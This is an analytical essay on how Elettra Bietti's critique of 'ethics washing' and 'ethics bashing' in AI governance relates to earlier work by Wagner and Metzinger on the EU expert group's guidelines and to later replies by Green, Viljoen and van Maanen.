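# How Elettra Bietti's Critique of Ethics Washing and Ethics Bashing Has Been Received in AI Ethics and Governance

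## The first critiques of ethics washing, 2018 to 2019: Ben Wagner and Thomas Metzinger

Elettra Bietti is a legal scholar at Northeastern University School of Law. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she argued that technology companies engage in "ethics washing" by using the language and institutions of ethics to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. She also argued that many critics have reacted with "ethics bashing", dismissing ethics and moral philosophy altogether. Ben Wagner, then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, had already made the argument about ethics washing in 2018. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who helped write the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, made it in 2019.

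### The backlash and the spread of principles

Wagner and Metzinger wrote during what newspapers called the "techlash", a growing public hostility to the large technology companies. Green (2021) lists the scandals behind it in the introduction to the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*. In 2016, fraudulent stories spread through social media during the US presidential election, and ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. In 2018, journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users to target political advertisements, and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage. Many people in industry and universities concluded that engineers had paid too little attention to ethics, and responded with courses,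 advisory boards and many published statements of principle.

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles. Jessica Fjeld, one of the researchers, recalled feeling in early 2018 that a new set appeared "every other day". Green counts two of the 36 from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched more widely for *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* and found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had written the most, with 19, followed by government agencies with 18 and universities and research institutes with nine. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, but no principle appeared in all 84, and the same word often meant different things in different documents. Jobin and her colleagues already mentioned the suspicion that companies were using such documents "to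 eschew regulation altogether".

### Wagner: ethics as the new self-regulation

Wagner (2018) turned the suspicion into an argument in a five-page chapter, *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. In a footnote, he credits the term "ethics-washing", which appears in his subtitle, to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. The term follows "greenwashing", the older name for empty environmental claims. It caught on, and Harcourt (2026) writes in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that most people now know it.

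According to Wagner, nearly all policy makers agree that something must be done about technology, but few can say what. Ethics then looks like a concrete and easy option, since it doesn't require passing a law. He therefore writes that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation'", where self-regulation means rules that companies set and enforce for themselves. He immediately adds that this is unfair to people who think long and hard about ethical frameworks. He objects to how companies and governments use the word "ethics".

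Wagner's first example is a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at the AI company Google DeepMind repeatedly told the audience how ethically DeepMind was acting. (An earlier version of the text, published by DataEthics.eu as *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation*, places the panel at the Conference on World Affairs in 2018.) Yet the company had handled the health data of 1.6 million people in Britain without a legal basis. According to Wagner, she blamed the British government for this. The example is weak evidence about DeepMind because it relies on a critic's paraphrase of one unnamed speaker. But it does show, as Taylor and Dencik (2020) conclude in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, that a company can follow its own ethics statement and still break the law.

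Wagner's larger target is the European Commission, which had announced that it would develop AI ethics guidelines "on the basis of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights". The Charter is already law, so he asks why the Commission didn't simply call for its implementation in digital technology. He argues that once officials treat the Charter's rights as material for a voluntary guideline, they become "potential" rights, which nobody can currently claim and which provide no legal recourse when a company violates them. The Commission had threatened stricter regulation without saying when it would come or what it would contain, so presumably it would act only after many widely known violations. Wagner takes this to an absurd conclusion by asking whether a company that wants the rights to become binding should violate them as often as it can.

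The contents changed too. The Commission meant to draw on principles from its advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. These principles added sustainability, which Wagner considers unrelated to fundamental rights, and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. The group had also warned of "ethics shopping", meaning that companies would move AI work to regions with lower ethical standards. Later writers, including Taylor and Dencik, use the phrase to mean choosing whichever principles constrain one's conduct least.

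The argument about potential rights has a gap. A guideline that builds on the Charter does not repeal it, so people can still enforce in court any rights they could enforce before. The argument works better as a claim about how officials spend their time, because while they are busy with guidelines they are not writing the legislation that would apply those rights to AI.

Wagner does not conclude that ethics is useless. Law and ethics can both improve conduct, he thinks, and they should meet in the design of technology. That leaves him needing a way to tell a serious framework from a decorative one. He calls an approach "thick", whether its authors speak of ethics or of human rights, if it meets at least six conditions, and "thin" otherwise:

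1. Everyone with a stake in the technology takes part, early and regularly.
2. There is a mechanism for independent oversight from outside, which need not be public.
3. The organisation makes its decisions by transparent procedures that show why it took them.
4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can plausibly justify choosing these values and rights over others.
5. Ethics does not substitute for fundamental rights or human rights.
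6. The organisation states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner writes that by this measure both DeepMind and the Commission fall short in many respects. He does not go through the criteria case by case, and he was judging the Commission on an announcement, since the guidelines did not yet exist. He cites a statute, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as something close to a thick approach. He concludes that when ethics replaces regulation or rights, "both ethics, rights and technology suffer."

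### Metzinger: testimony from the expert group

Metzinger knew first-hand how the guidelines were written because he belonged to the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) that the Commission had asked to write them. The group's 52 members worked on the text for nine months. At a seminar in the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, about three weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger showed slides that listed 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He noted that only four of the 52 were philosophers. In *No red lines*, which the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta count the industry's lobbying associations together with the companies and arrive at 26 members, half of the group.

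On another slide Metzinger defined ethics washing as "organizing and cultivating ethical debates" in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Because this definition depends on purpose, it would cover even an excellent ethics board if a company had set it up to stall legislators, but not a useless one set up sincerely. Critics must therefore prove motive, which is easy to dispute. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) gives an example. Metzinger criticised the Technical University of Munich for accepting $7.5 million from Facebook to found an AI ethics centre, and said that nobody believed Facebook was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the head of the centre, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever the company's motives. That is a fair answer to a charge about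 motives, but in April 2019 the centre was too new to have any outcomes.

Metzinger's best evidence came from the expert group's dispute over red lines, the uses of AI that a document declares non-negotiably off limits. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define some. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, the automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Many industry members then pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Taylor and Dencik quote his testimony to the Parliament that the industry participants insisted on keeping both "red lines" and "non-negotiable" out of the text, and neither term appears in it.

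Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member of the group, supported Metzinger's account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Taylor and Dencik also describe the episode, but they don't provide independent confirmation because they rely on Metzinger.

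The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, has a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI". Its first four topics are identification without consent, covert AI systems, mass citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. These are the subjects on Metzinger's list, but already in this draft, months before the final text, they were no longer presented as prohibitions. The members added a note that the section had "sparked lively discussions" and that they had not reached agreement. The note confirms that there was a dispute, but the account of who won it, and by what pressure, comes from Metzinger and Pachl.

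The disputes over the draft did not simply divide industry from the ethicists. Metzinger wanted to keep a passage on longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness and general AI that improves itself without supervision, but it was reduced to a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. Bergmann, who worked for a company, had helped to write the red lines.

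Taylor and Dencik do have their own evidence for the wider claim that companies use ethics to put off law. From 2014 to 2019 they observed and interviewed people in technology firms and at data ethics conferences, finishing with a small set of interviews in Europe. They found that companies' ethics guidelines tend to emerge when a firm's reputation is suffering and regulators may limit its business model. Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told them that much of the debate "is really about how do we avoid regulation", a view one might expect from a campaigner. Norberto Andrade, a policy manager at Facebook, said that ethics was "becoming an important platform for legal discussions". Taylor and Dencik take this as a sign that the company used ethics to manage its position on regulation, but it could also mean that ethics prepares the way for law. Some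 motives had little to do with legislators. At the data analytics company Palantir, a director of the team that gives employees ethical guidance said its work helped to attract left-leaning engineers who would otherwise have stayed away.

In the newspaper article *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger accused the Commission's project of "ethical white-washing" but also called its guidelines the best in the world. He described them as "a compromise of which I am not proud" and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. His praise was partly relative to those countries, but he also approved of some of the content. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes a passage in which Metzinger calls the legal anchoring in European values "excellent" and the abstract principles "at least acceptable". Metzinger thought that the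 substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed. In excerpts reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he also dismisses "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that an untrustworthy company with reliable AI will misbehave more effectively.

### The guidelines as a first step toward law

Other members of the group were more hopeful about the guidelines. Fanny Hidvegi, a member who worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now, argued with Daniel Leufer in its *Laying down the law on AI* that principles based on the Charter would make the later move to regulation "more straightforward". This nearly reverses Wagner's argument that rights were being diluted into ethics, since Hidvegi and Leufer thought legislators could later turn the ethics into law. But they also called the process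 "misguided from the start", complained of a business majority (although businesses made up at most half the group), and urged the Commission to set red lines after all. cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a think tank brief, also called the guidelines a useful first step and asked for more concrete examples. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that stakeholders overall welcomed the guidelines' practical nature, though a favourable account is to be expected from the body that ordered them.

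The group's members had declared in the December draft that they did not intend the guidelines to replace or deter regulation. Such a declaration is easy to make, and what the group did matters more. Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 it broke off its discussion of laws because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late, so the guidelines delayed that discussion, whether or not anyone planned it.

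In February 2020 the Commission did propose binding rules, in a White Paper that would require high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity check before companies could sell them in Europe. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, reviewed it in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* and called the checks its strongest proposal. They also welcomed its attention to climate change and to risks to mental health, but they found fewer strong points than they had hoped for, and they objected to its crude division into high-risk and low-risk sectors and its silence on autonomous weapons. They were also angry that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results, and they concluded that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law that bans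 certain uses outright, including social scoring, one of the red lines that had disappeared from the guidelines.

The EU's AI Act refutes the strong version of the ethics washing charge, that guidelines would permanently replace law. It does not refute the claim that guidelines delayed law, which is most of what Metzinger's definition covers. Five years passed between the guidelines and the Act, and nobody can say how many would have passed without them. The Act also does not prove that the guidelines were a first step toward law. By Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's account, the Commission drafted its White Paper without direct input from the expert group, although it kept the language of trustworthiness. Because the Act is a European law, it is no evidence about the purpose of the documents issued in the United States, which had produced more of the 84 in Jobin and her colleagues' count than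 any other country.

Wagner and Metzinger both criticised ethics washing without wanting less ethics. Metzinger asked the EU to put 12.5% of its AI investment into an ethics hub and a network for teaching and public education across European universities. He represented the European University Association in the EU's expert group on AI, so the proposal suited the institutions he represented. Wagner wanted more rigorous ethical frameworks and offered criteria that outsiders can apply to any company or government, whereas Metzinger gave testimony about one committee.

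The two approaches also identify different failures. Wagner's six criteria cover how an organisation arrives at its commitments, who oversees them and how they relate to the law, but not whether they forbid anything. The expert group would do fairly well on several of these criteria. It received more than 500 comments on its draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), justified its principles by the Charter, and told developers that they had to obey the law in any case. It would do badly on independent oversight, because following the guidelines was voluntary. Still, a document could satisfy all six criteria and contain no red lines, and the loss of the red lines was central to Metzinger's complaint. His definition covers that case, but only someone who knows what happened in the meetings could apply it. A reader of the final guidelines alone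 could not tell that two members had drawn up a list of things Europe should never do.

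## Bietti's argument against both ethics washing and ethics bashing, 2020 to 2021

Bietti opens her article with two publicly reported episodes at Google. In late March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, made up of eight outsiders who would advise it on the responsible development of AI. (She dates the announcement to 26 May, evidently a slip, since MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) covered the protests on 1 April.) In all, 2,556 Google workers signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on gay and transgender people. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council after little more than a week. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response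 to employee criticism*, the company explained that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

The other episode is the departure of Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in Google's Ethical AI team, in December 2020. In Bietti's account, Google fired Gebru for an internal letter about her superiors' resistance to a paper she had co-authored on the dangers of large language models. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* uses the more neutral phrase "contentious exit", and adds that Google had held up the team as a model for more than three years.

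Bietti presented the first version of the paper, ten pages long, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Barcelona in January 2020. The *Journal of Social Computing* published an 18-page version in its September 2021 issue, and only this version could include Gebru. In 2020 Bietti began her list of the misunderstandings behind ethics bashing with the view that ethics is a communications strategy, a cover for bad behaviour. In the abstract of a talk in Toronto in February 2021, she began instead with the habit of setting philosophy against law, and the journal article keeps that order. The 2020 paper's references do not include Paul Nemitz, the lawyer she argues with in 2021. Her dispute with people who prefer law to ethics therefore seems largely new in the second version.

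### Ethics as a means and ethics as inquiry

Bietti uses "ethics" for the moral rhetoric of technology circles and "moral philosophy" for reasoned inquiry into values. To show what moral philosophy can do, she compares three answers to the question of what is wrong with surveillance. Someone who thinks surveillance stunts people by making them censor themselves may still accept uses of data that open up worthwhile opportunities, provided everybody gets them. Someone who worries about harms such as discrimination will want rules that reduce the harm. Someone who sees covert surveillance as a denial of equal respect may want to ban it altogether. These views would lead to different laws, and a legislator who feels only that surveillance is "creepy" has no way to choose between them.

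Bietti argues that the same ethical work can have both instrumental value through its results and intrinsic value as a process of inquiry, particularly for the people who engage in it. Her central claim is that ethics loses moral value for society the more people pursue it for outcomes unrelated to the inquiry, such as profit or reputation. She then argues that ethics washing and ethics bashing share a mistake. Companies treat ethics as a means of looking good, and critics who see this conclude that ethics is only a means of looking good.

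The parallel between ethics washing and ethics bashing is inexact because the article uses "instrumental" for both the benefit that a company gets from ethical work and the benefit that society gets. A company that uses ethics to improve its reputation wants the benefit for itself. A critic who rejects ethics boards because they protect nobody is concerned with the benefit to society, as is Bietti when she argues that corporate ethics does little good. Critics can therefore reasonably judge ethics boards by their results. They go wrong only if they infer from the boards' failure that moral reasoning is useless.

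Bietti grants that philosophers' work is often too abstract for urgent questions, that Western men have dominated the discipline, and that employers can use philosophical work for commercial ends. One of her examples is MIT's Moral Machine, which turned the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to let die, into a mass online game in the hope of deriving guidelines for self-driving cars. She thinks this kind of work has had little practical success and should pay closer attention to context.

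### The three fallacies of ethics bashing

The first fallacy is to draw a sharp line between ethics and law, and Bietti names Nemitz as an opponent on this point. Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission who had led its work on the General Data Protection Regulation, asked in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018) which problems of AI a democracy can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable laws. His answer relies on the "principle of essentiality", a constitutional doctrine that requires a parliament to legislate on anything that touches fundamental rights or is important to the state. By this test, AI's use of personal data needs no new law because the Regulation already covers it, but a law is needed for machines that join political debates without identifying themselves. Nemitz also suspected that companies were financing work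 on AI ethics to delay legislation.

Bietti objects that this way of dividing the work presupposes legal positivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* defines positivism as the thesis that the existence and content of law depend on social facts, such as what a legislature has enacted, and not on whether the law is good. She responds by drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that moral principles help determine what the law is. If he was right, leaving a problem to law does not avoid ethics, because people reason morally whenever they write, interpret or apply a law.

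But Nemitz's argument doesn't depend on positivism, which is a theory of what makes something law. Positivists do not hold that law is superior to ethics or that a law's merits are unimportant. Nemitz prefers laws to ethics codes because laws have democratic legitimacy and the state can enforce them against powerful companies. A follower of Dworkin can accept both reasons, since even on Dworkin's view, legal rights depend on what political institutions have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* gives the example of someone who buys a defective mobile phone in London and can make the seller repair or replace it. The buyer has this right because the EU and the British Parliament legislated for it. A code of ethics the seller wrote for itself would not have created the right under either theory.

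The charge also fits Nemitz's text poorly. He calls ethics "a good thing" and thinks ethical rules can be precursors of law. He relies on "wise judges" to adapt statutes to new circumstances and even cites a work on "post-positivist law". He rejects ethics only as a replacement for legislation, and Bietti rejects that too, since she writes that morality itself requires effective laws and robust external checks on AI.

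Bietti has a better case against the form of Nemitz's question. To decide which problems touch fundamental rights, a parliament has to reason about which interests are fundamental, so his principle of essentiality depends on the kind of inquiry she defends. Otherwise, the two seem to differ mostly over the word "ethics", which Nemitz usually uses to mean company codes and self-regulation. That is close to how Bietti uses it. She later blames much ethics bashing on a "linguistic misunderstanding" in which people confuse corporate ethics with moral philosophy, and her dispute with Nemitz looks like an example.

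The second fallacy is to equate ethics with self-interested politics, so that any moral argument looks like a tactic serving whoever funds it. The third is to oppose ethics to justice, as if ethics were a narrow matter for individuals and designers while justice dealt with inequality and power. Bietti takes this contrast from Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, who described it as a central topic at the 2019 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

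Bietti agrees with the critics that making an algorithm fairer does nothing about exploitation, surveillance or environmental damage. But she argues that anyone who objects to those things is already making a moral claim. A critic who says "we need justice, not ethics" lets the companies decide what "ethics" means, when the better reply is that their ethics is bad ethics. This is hard to dispute, at least for critics who think the companies are doing something wrong.

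It is less clear how many people commit the fallacies. Bietti writes in one place that criticism of ethics washing has "sometimes bordered" on bashing, and in another that the fallacy is "frequent". She gives the example of the human rights expert Philip Alston, who said at a 2018 event that he wanted to "strangle ethics", but notes that he was joking. She quotes nobody who seriously holds that moral philosophy is worthless.

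### Three moral arguments against corporate ethics

After defending moral philosophy, Bietti uses it to criticize the companies. She makes three arguments, and one of her own examples, Facebook's Oversight Board, is a difficult test for them. Facebook created the Board and appointed outside experts to rule on disputed decisions about what users may post. The First Amendment leaves US legislators little room to regulate online speech, so supporters saw the Board as a workable way to restrain the company.

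Bietti first argues that ethical work inside companies does little good for society, because the company commissions it, pays for it and can overrule it. She writes that Apple forbade its philosopher in residence, Joshua Cohen, to make public appearances, though in 2020 she had written only that he did not seem to be allowed to. Microsoft's AI ethics board does not disclose the reasons for its decisions. Google dismissed Gebru and later her colleague Margaret Mitchell. Companies also influence outside debate by funding research and choosing which academics to work with. Bietti infers that an ethics board can hardly initiate red lines on the use of AI in policing or credit scoring, since its role is to advise within the existing business model.

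She grants that the Oversight Board may bring needed transparency but expects it to serve Facebook more than its users. In her view, it gives the company an argument against intervention by courts and legislators, and leaves it free to decide how the News Feed algorithms choose what each user sees. These are predictions, and she does not examine any of the Board's rulings, although it had been deciding cases for most of a year when she revised the article in November 2021.

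Two of Bietti's other examples count partly against her argument. Bryson (2019), a member of Google's cancelled council, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the council was going to spend an entire day of its first meeting testing a draft policy on facial recognition. The people she had talked to at Google seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. Bryson had agreed to serve, so she had some reason to defend the council, and Google had written the policy before it consulted any of the members. Even so, she describes work on a serious question. Bietti reports that the ethics board of Axon, which sells cameras to police forces, went further and recognised the importance of public oversight of facial recognition. She claims that the primary function of ethical work inside a company "cannot" be to benefit society, but the example of Axon's board suggests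 it would be safer to say that it rarely is.

Her second argument concerns the quality of the inquiry. Many philosophers join companies in good faith, so she sets their intentions aside and looks at the scope of their work, in particular whether they can question what their employer wants. If a facial recognition algorithm identifies white people more accurately than Black people, an ethicist who recommends fixing it is right, but has not yet asked whether the police, or anyone else, should use it at all. If the company forbids that question, or the ethicist chooses to ignore it, the inquiry loses much of its intrinsic value.

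Bietti does not apply this test to the Oversight Board in detail, but the result follows from her description of it. Its members can argue freely and well about whether a post should stay up, but their remit does not cover whether the News Feed, the part of the business that earns the money, should have shown that post to millions of people.

People harmed by a product, such as a man wrongly arrested because of a faulty match, have little reason to care whether the company's philosopher was free to think. Christoph Lütge made a similar point about his Facebook-funded centre in Munich when he said that the outcome is what counts. Bietti's best reply is that an ethics team's scope affects outcomes, because a team that may only ask about accuracy will never advise a police force to do without the technology. But free inquiry is then valuable because it prevents harm, which is again instrumental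 value. The argument is still useful on this reading, because restrictions on an ethics team are an early sign that its work won't protect the public, and outsiders can look for them before anyone gets hurt.

Bietti's third argument is that corporate ethics, even when it is sincere and does some good, may freeze "popular imagination". Once an ethics body has considered a contested practice, people may take the practice to be acceptable, and the company gains what she calls a "legitimacy buffer". Activists with little money are then left to monitor the technology. With the Oversight Board, the public argues about whether Facebook removed the right posts by a fair procedure, and loses sight of more disruptive changes to how the platform works.

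This is the most original of the three and has the least evidence behind it. Bietti cites no study comparing what the public believes before and after a company sets up an ethics body, and her wording is cautious ("may have the effect"). Her opening examples suggest the opposite. After Google's council collapsed, MIT Technology Review asked outside experts what the company should do instead, in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, and Bietti herself notes the powerful social media backlash over Gebru and Mitchell. But in both cases, people started arguing because an ethics project had failed in public. A board that never causes a scandal might still have the effect she fears, and that effect would be much harder to notice.

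### IBM's exit from facial recognition

Bietti uses IBM as an example of a company that gave up a harmful product, and with it a long-standing position, because of outside political pressure rather than its internal ethics procedures. On 8 June 2020, two weeks after police killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, IBM (2020) told Congress in a letter that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology. Amazon and Microsoft made similar announcements.

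The timing supports her, and so does the letter, in which IBM also welcomed a police reform bill. But the timing doesn't show what people inside IBM had been saying. Some of them may have argued against the product for years and succeeded only when the protests gave them leverage. If so, both the pressure and the internal ethical arguments mattered.

Later events damage the example more. Three years later, IBM returned to the facial recognition market with a contract from the British Home Office, Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* gives the contract's value as £54.7 million and its purposes as immigration control, passports and visas, and police investigations. An IBM spokesperson said the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment", according to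 WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023). Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, objected to the contract because it could affect people's rights in immigration enforcement.

The protests obtained a promise that IBM worded itself, and IBM decides what "general purpose" means. The example is therefore weaker evidence that outside pressure succeeds where internal ethics fails, but it better supports Bietti's more general point that society gains little as long as the company makes the final decision. Public pressure fades, and without a law nothing held IBM to a stricter reading of its letter.

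### Ethical inquiry outside the company

Bietti qualifies her conclusion more than her title suggests. She writes that "many" internal efforts to construct a corporate ethics, particularly around AI, "largely remain a façade", though there are no doubt exceptions. She considers self-regulation sometimes "actually welcome", for instance where a public agency is unlikely to be effective and a company's own rules can bring real improvements. She wants companies to keep thinking about ethics, but she wants change to originate "primarily" outside them. In her view, the philosophers and boards who assess technology need mandates that reach beyond the company, and companies should not be their only or main source of funding. She does not say who should fund them instead or what the new institutions would look like.

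Bietti cites Wagner for the term "ethics washing". She takes her account of the dispute over red lines in the EU's expert group from Taylor and Dencik, whom she quotes, and does not cite Metzinger in 2021. Neither Wagner nor Metzinger is an ethics basher by her definition. She adds to their criticism the question of scope, or what a board may not discuss. An outsider can often answer this from the board's mandate, without having to prove anyone's motive. But the question would not have helped with the EU guidelines, because the expert group was free to discuss red lines and dropped them anyway.

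## How other scholars have cited, used and disputed the paper, 2021 to 2026

In April 2026, Crossref, a registry where academic publishers record their articles and reference lists, listed 168 citations of Bietti's conference paper. By June 2026, the 2020 version on SSRN, a site where scholars post their work for free, had 3,169 downloads and 15,714 abstract views. Downloads are a loose measure of influence, since people can download a paper without reading it.

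No single count includes every citation of the argument, so the figure of 168 is an underestimate. Crossref counts citations of the 2020 conference paper and the 2021 journal article separately, and SSRN also holds two versions. Google Scholar usually gives higher counts because it also searches theses and drafts.

Three of the works that cite Bietti's paper use it in very different ways. Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar writing in *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites the conference version once, in a passage on whether talk of ethics displaces regulation. Van Maanen (2022) also cites the conference version in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, and takes up both ethics washing and the danger of dismissing ethics because of it. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, cite the journal article and take only the idea of ethics bashing from it.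 Three works out of well over a hundred can't show how scholars usually read Bietti, but they do contain real objections.

### Green on lending companies credibility

The earliest replies came from Bietti's colleagues. All the contributors to *Technology Ethics in Action*, including Bietti, had attended weekly meetings of a Harvard working group on ethical technology between 2017 and 2020. Ben Green, who edited the issue, thanks Bietti for comments on his introduction, Bietti thanks Green, and Viljoen thanks them both. The contributors rarely name each other when they disagree, so their disagreements are easy to miss.

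Green agrees that moral philosophy is essential to improving technology, but he notes that people in technology use "ethics" to mean moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance, often without saying which. A philosopher who argues in public that ethics matters may therefore help a company whose "ethics" is a compliance checklist. Green warns defenders of moral philosophy not to "inadvertently legitimize" superficial practice. He names no one and does not cite Bietti among his 165 references, but she is the most obvious such defender in the issue. He also warns critics that if they leave ethics to the companies, they give up something useful for their own arguments, and here he agrees with her.

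Green's historical example is the Asilomar conference. In the 1970s, when Americans were calling for more public say over genetic engineering, biologists met in California to discuss its risks. The organisers left biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants redefined what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could judge. Green sees the meeting as a way to keep regulators out, although it is often remembered as an act of self-sacrifice by scientists. He compares it to the removal of red lines from the EU's ethics guidelines. The comparison is imperfect, because the EU's expert group discussed its red lines before dropping them, but Asilomar does show that an ethical exercise can involve real restraint and still protect the people who run it.

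Bietti anticipated part of this. In the 2021 article she writes that a philosopher's work inside a company can do harm if its apparent neutrality helps to legitimise something controversial, such as secret algorithms. She wants the funding of such work disclosed and discussed. Her distinction between "ethics" and moral philosophy should also stop anyone from mistaking a defence of one for a defence of the other, but she doesn't keep to it. By the end of the article she is trying to reclaim the word "ethics", arguing that it must mean more than what companies make of it.

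Some critics of technology companies don't want the ethics label. In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, published an account of how the companies had steered academic work on "ethical AI". Others replied that he had overlooked the scholars and activists in the field who resist the companies. Ruha Benjamin, a prominent critic of racial bias in technology, answered that many of them do not frame their work as "ethical AI". Green thinks that counting these people as part of tech ethics gives the companies' version an undeserved radical reputation. Bietti is right that such critics reason morally whatever they call it, but that doesn't mean they should accept the label, and Green gives a good reason for refusing it.

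Green also wants to judge tech ethics by who defines it and what it changes, while Bietti puts more weight on its intrinsic value as inquiry. This difference matters for university teaching. Bietti praises "embedded ethics" courses, which bring philosophy into computer science degrees, for building common ground between disciplines. Green objects that ethics teaching in computer science tends to focus on the decisions of individual engineers, who have little power over what their companies do. Both could be right about the same course, since students might learn a great deal from it and then have no say in what their employers build.

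Green is also the colleague Bietti comes closest to calling an ethics basher. In a second article in the issue, he argues that data scientists should embrace politics instead of ethics. Bietti cites it as an example of drawing artificial lines between ethics, justice and political action, but she also cites it when she grants that the companies' focus on design is too narrow. She accepts most of his diagnosis but objects to how he uses the word "ethics".

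### Viljoen on the capture of law

Viljoen addresses people who say "we do not need ethics, we need regulation". She argues that companies can use law for cover just as they use ethics, and her main examples are Uber and Microsoft.

In 2017 Uber faced a criminal investigation into software it had used to evade city officials, a lawsuit over self-driving technology, driver protests about pay, and allegations of sexual harassment. Its board hired Eric Holder, a former US Attorney General, to investigate the workplace culture. The company then adopted new governance rules and replaced its chief executive. According to Viljoen, these changes made Uber look reformed and law-abiding but did not change the business model the drivers were complaining about.

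When Microsoft faced calls for a ban on facial recognition, it endorsed federal regulation, declined to sell the technology to police in California, and published six principles, including "lawful surveillance". Its chief legal officer, Brad Smith, compared a ban to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do. Viljoen argues that once a company has identified and given up the unlawful uses of a product, the remaining uses look legitimate.

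These examples are weaker evidence about law than they appear. Uber commissioned a private investigation and Microsoft wrote its own principles, so both companies were mostly regulating themselves while using the prestige of law. Bietti could cite either case as ethics washing with lawyers in place of philosophers.

Amazon's influence on legislation gives Viljoen better evidence. In Virginia, the company increased its political donations tenfold over four years, and legislators then passed a privacy bill that Amazon had drafted. In Washington State, its lobbyists had wording inserted into a 2017 biometric data law that meant the law would have "little, if any, direct impact" on Amazon's services. In Europe, companies used the consent rules of the General Data Protection Regulation to reintroduce technologies previously banned there.

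Companies can capture law too, but corporate ethics is easier to capture. Amazon had to court legislators for years to get a harmless statute, whereas a company can write a harmless ethics code itself. A later legislature can also strengthen a weak statute against the company's wishes, while only the company can strengthen its own code.

Viljoen also still sees a role for law. She wants elected legislatures to make it, for example through local bans on facial recognition, and she distrusts reforms that depend on courts. Her evidence is American and goes well beyond technology. She notes that more than sixty years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, over half of American schoolchildren are in districts where more than 75% of the students are white or more than 75% are nonwhite.

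Bietti cites Viljoen's article to support her claim that morality requires effective laws and external checks on AI. This is an odd use of the article, since much of it is about how laws fail. Still, the two arguments complement each other. Viljoen complains that people who call for "regulation" often don't say what the law should achieve. Bietti's comparison of three objections to surveillance shows how to say it, since each objection leads to a different law. Bietti's article has no answer to lobbying, which could lead legislators to pass Amazon's bill even after they had reasoned carefully about surveillance and reached the right conclusion.

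### Van Maanen's political alternative

Van Maanen, who is from outside the Harvard group, places Bietti among the "more optimistically inclined" scholars and agrees with her that a company's use of ethics differs from ethics as a valuable activity. He then asks why ethicists have been so bad at preventing companies from abusing ethics. Part of his answer is that academic ethicists spend too much time writing principles, which companies can adopt without changing anything.

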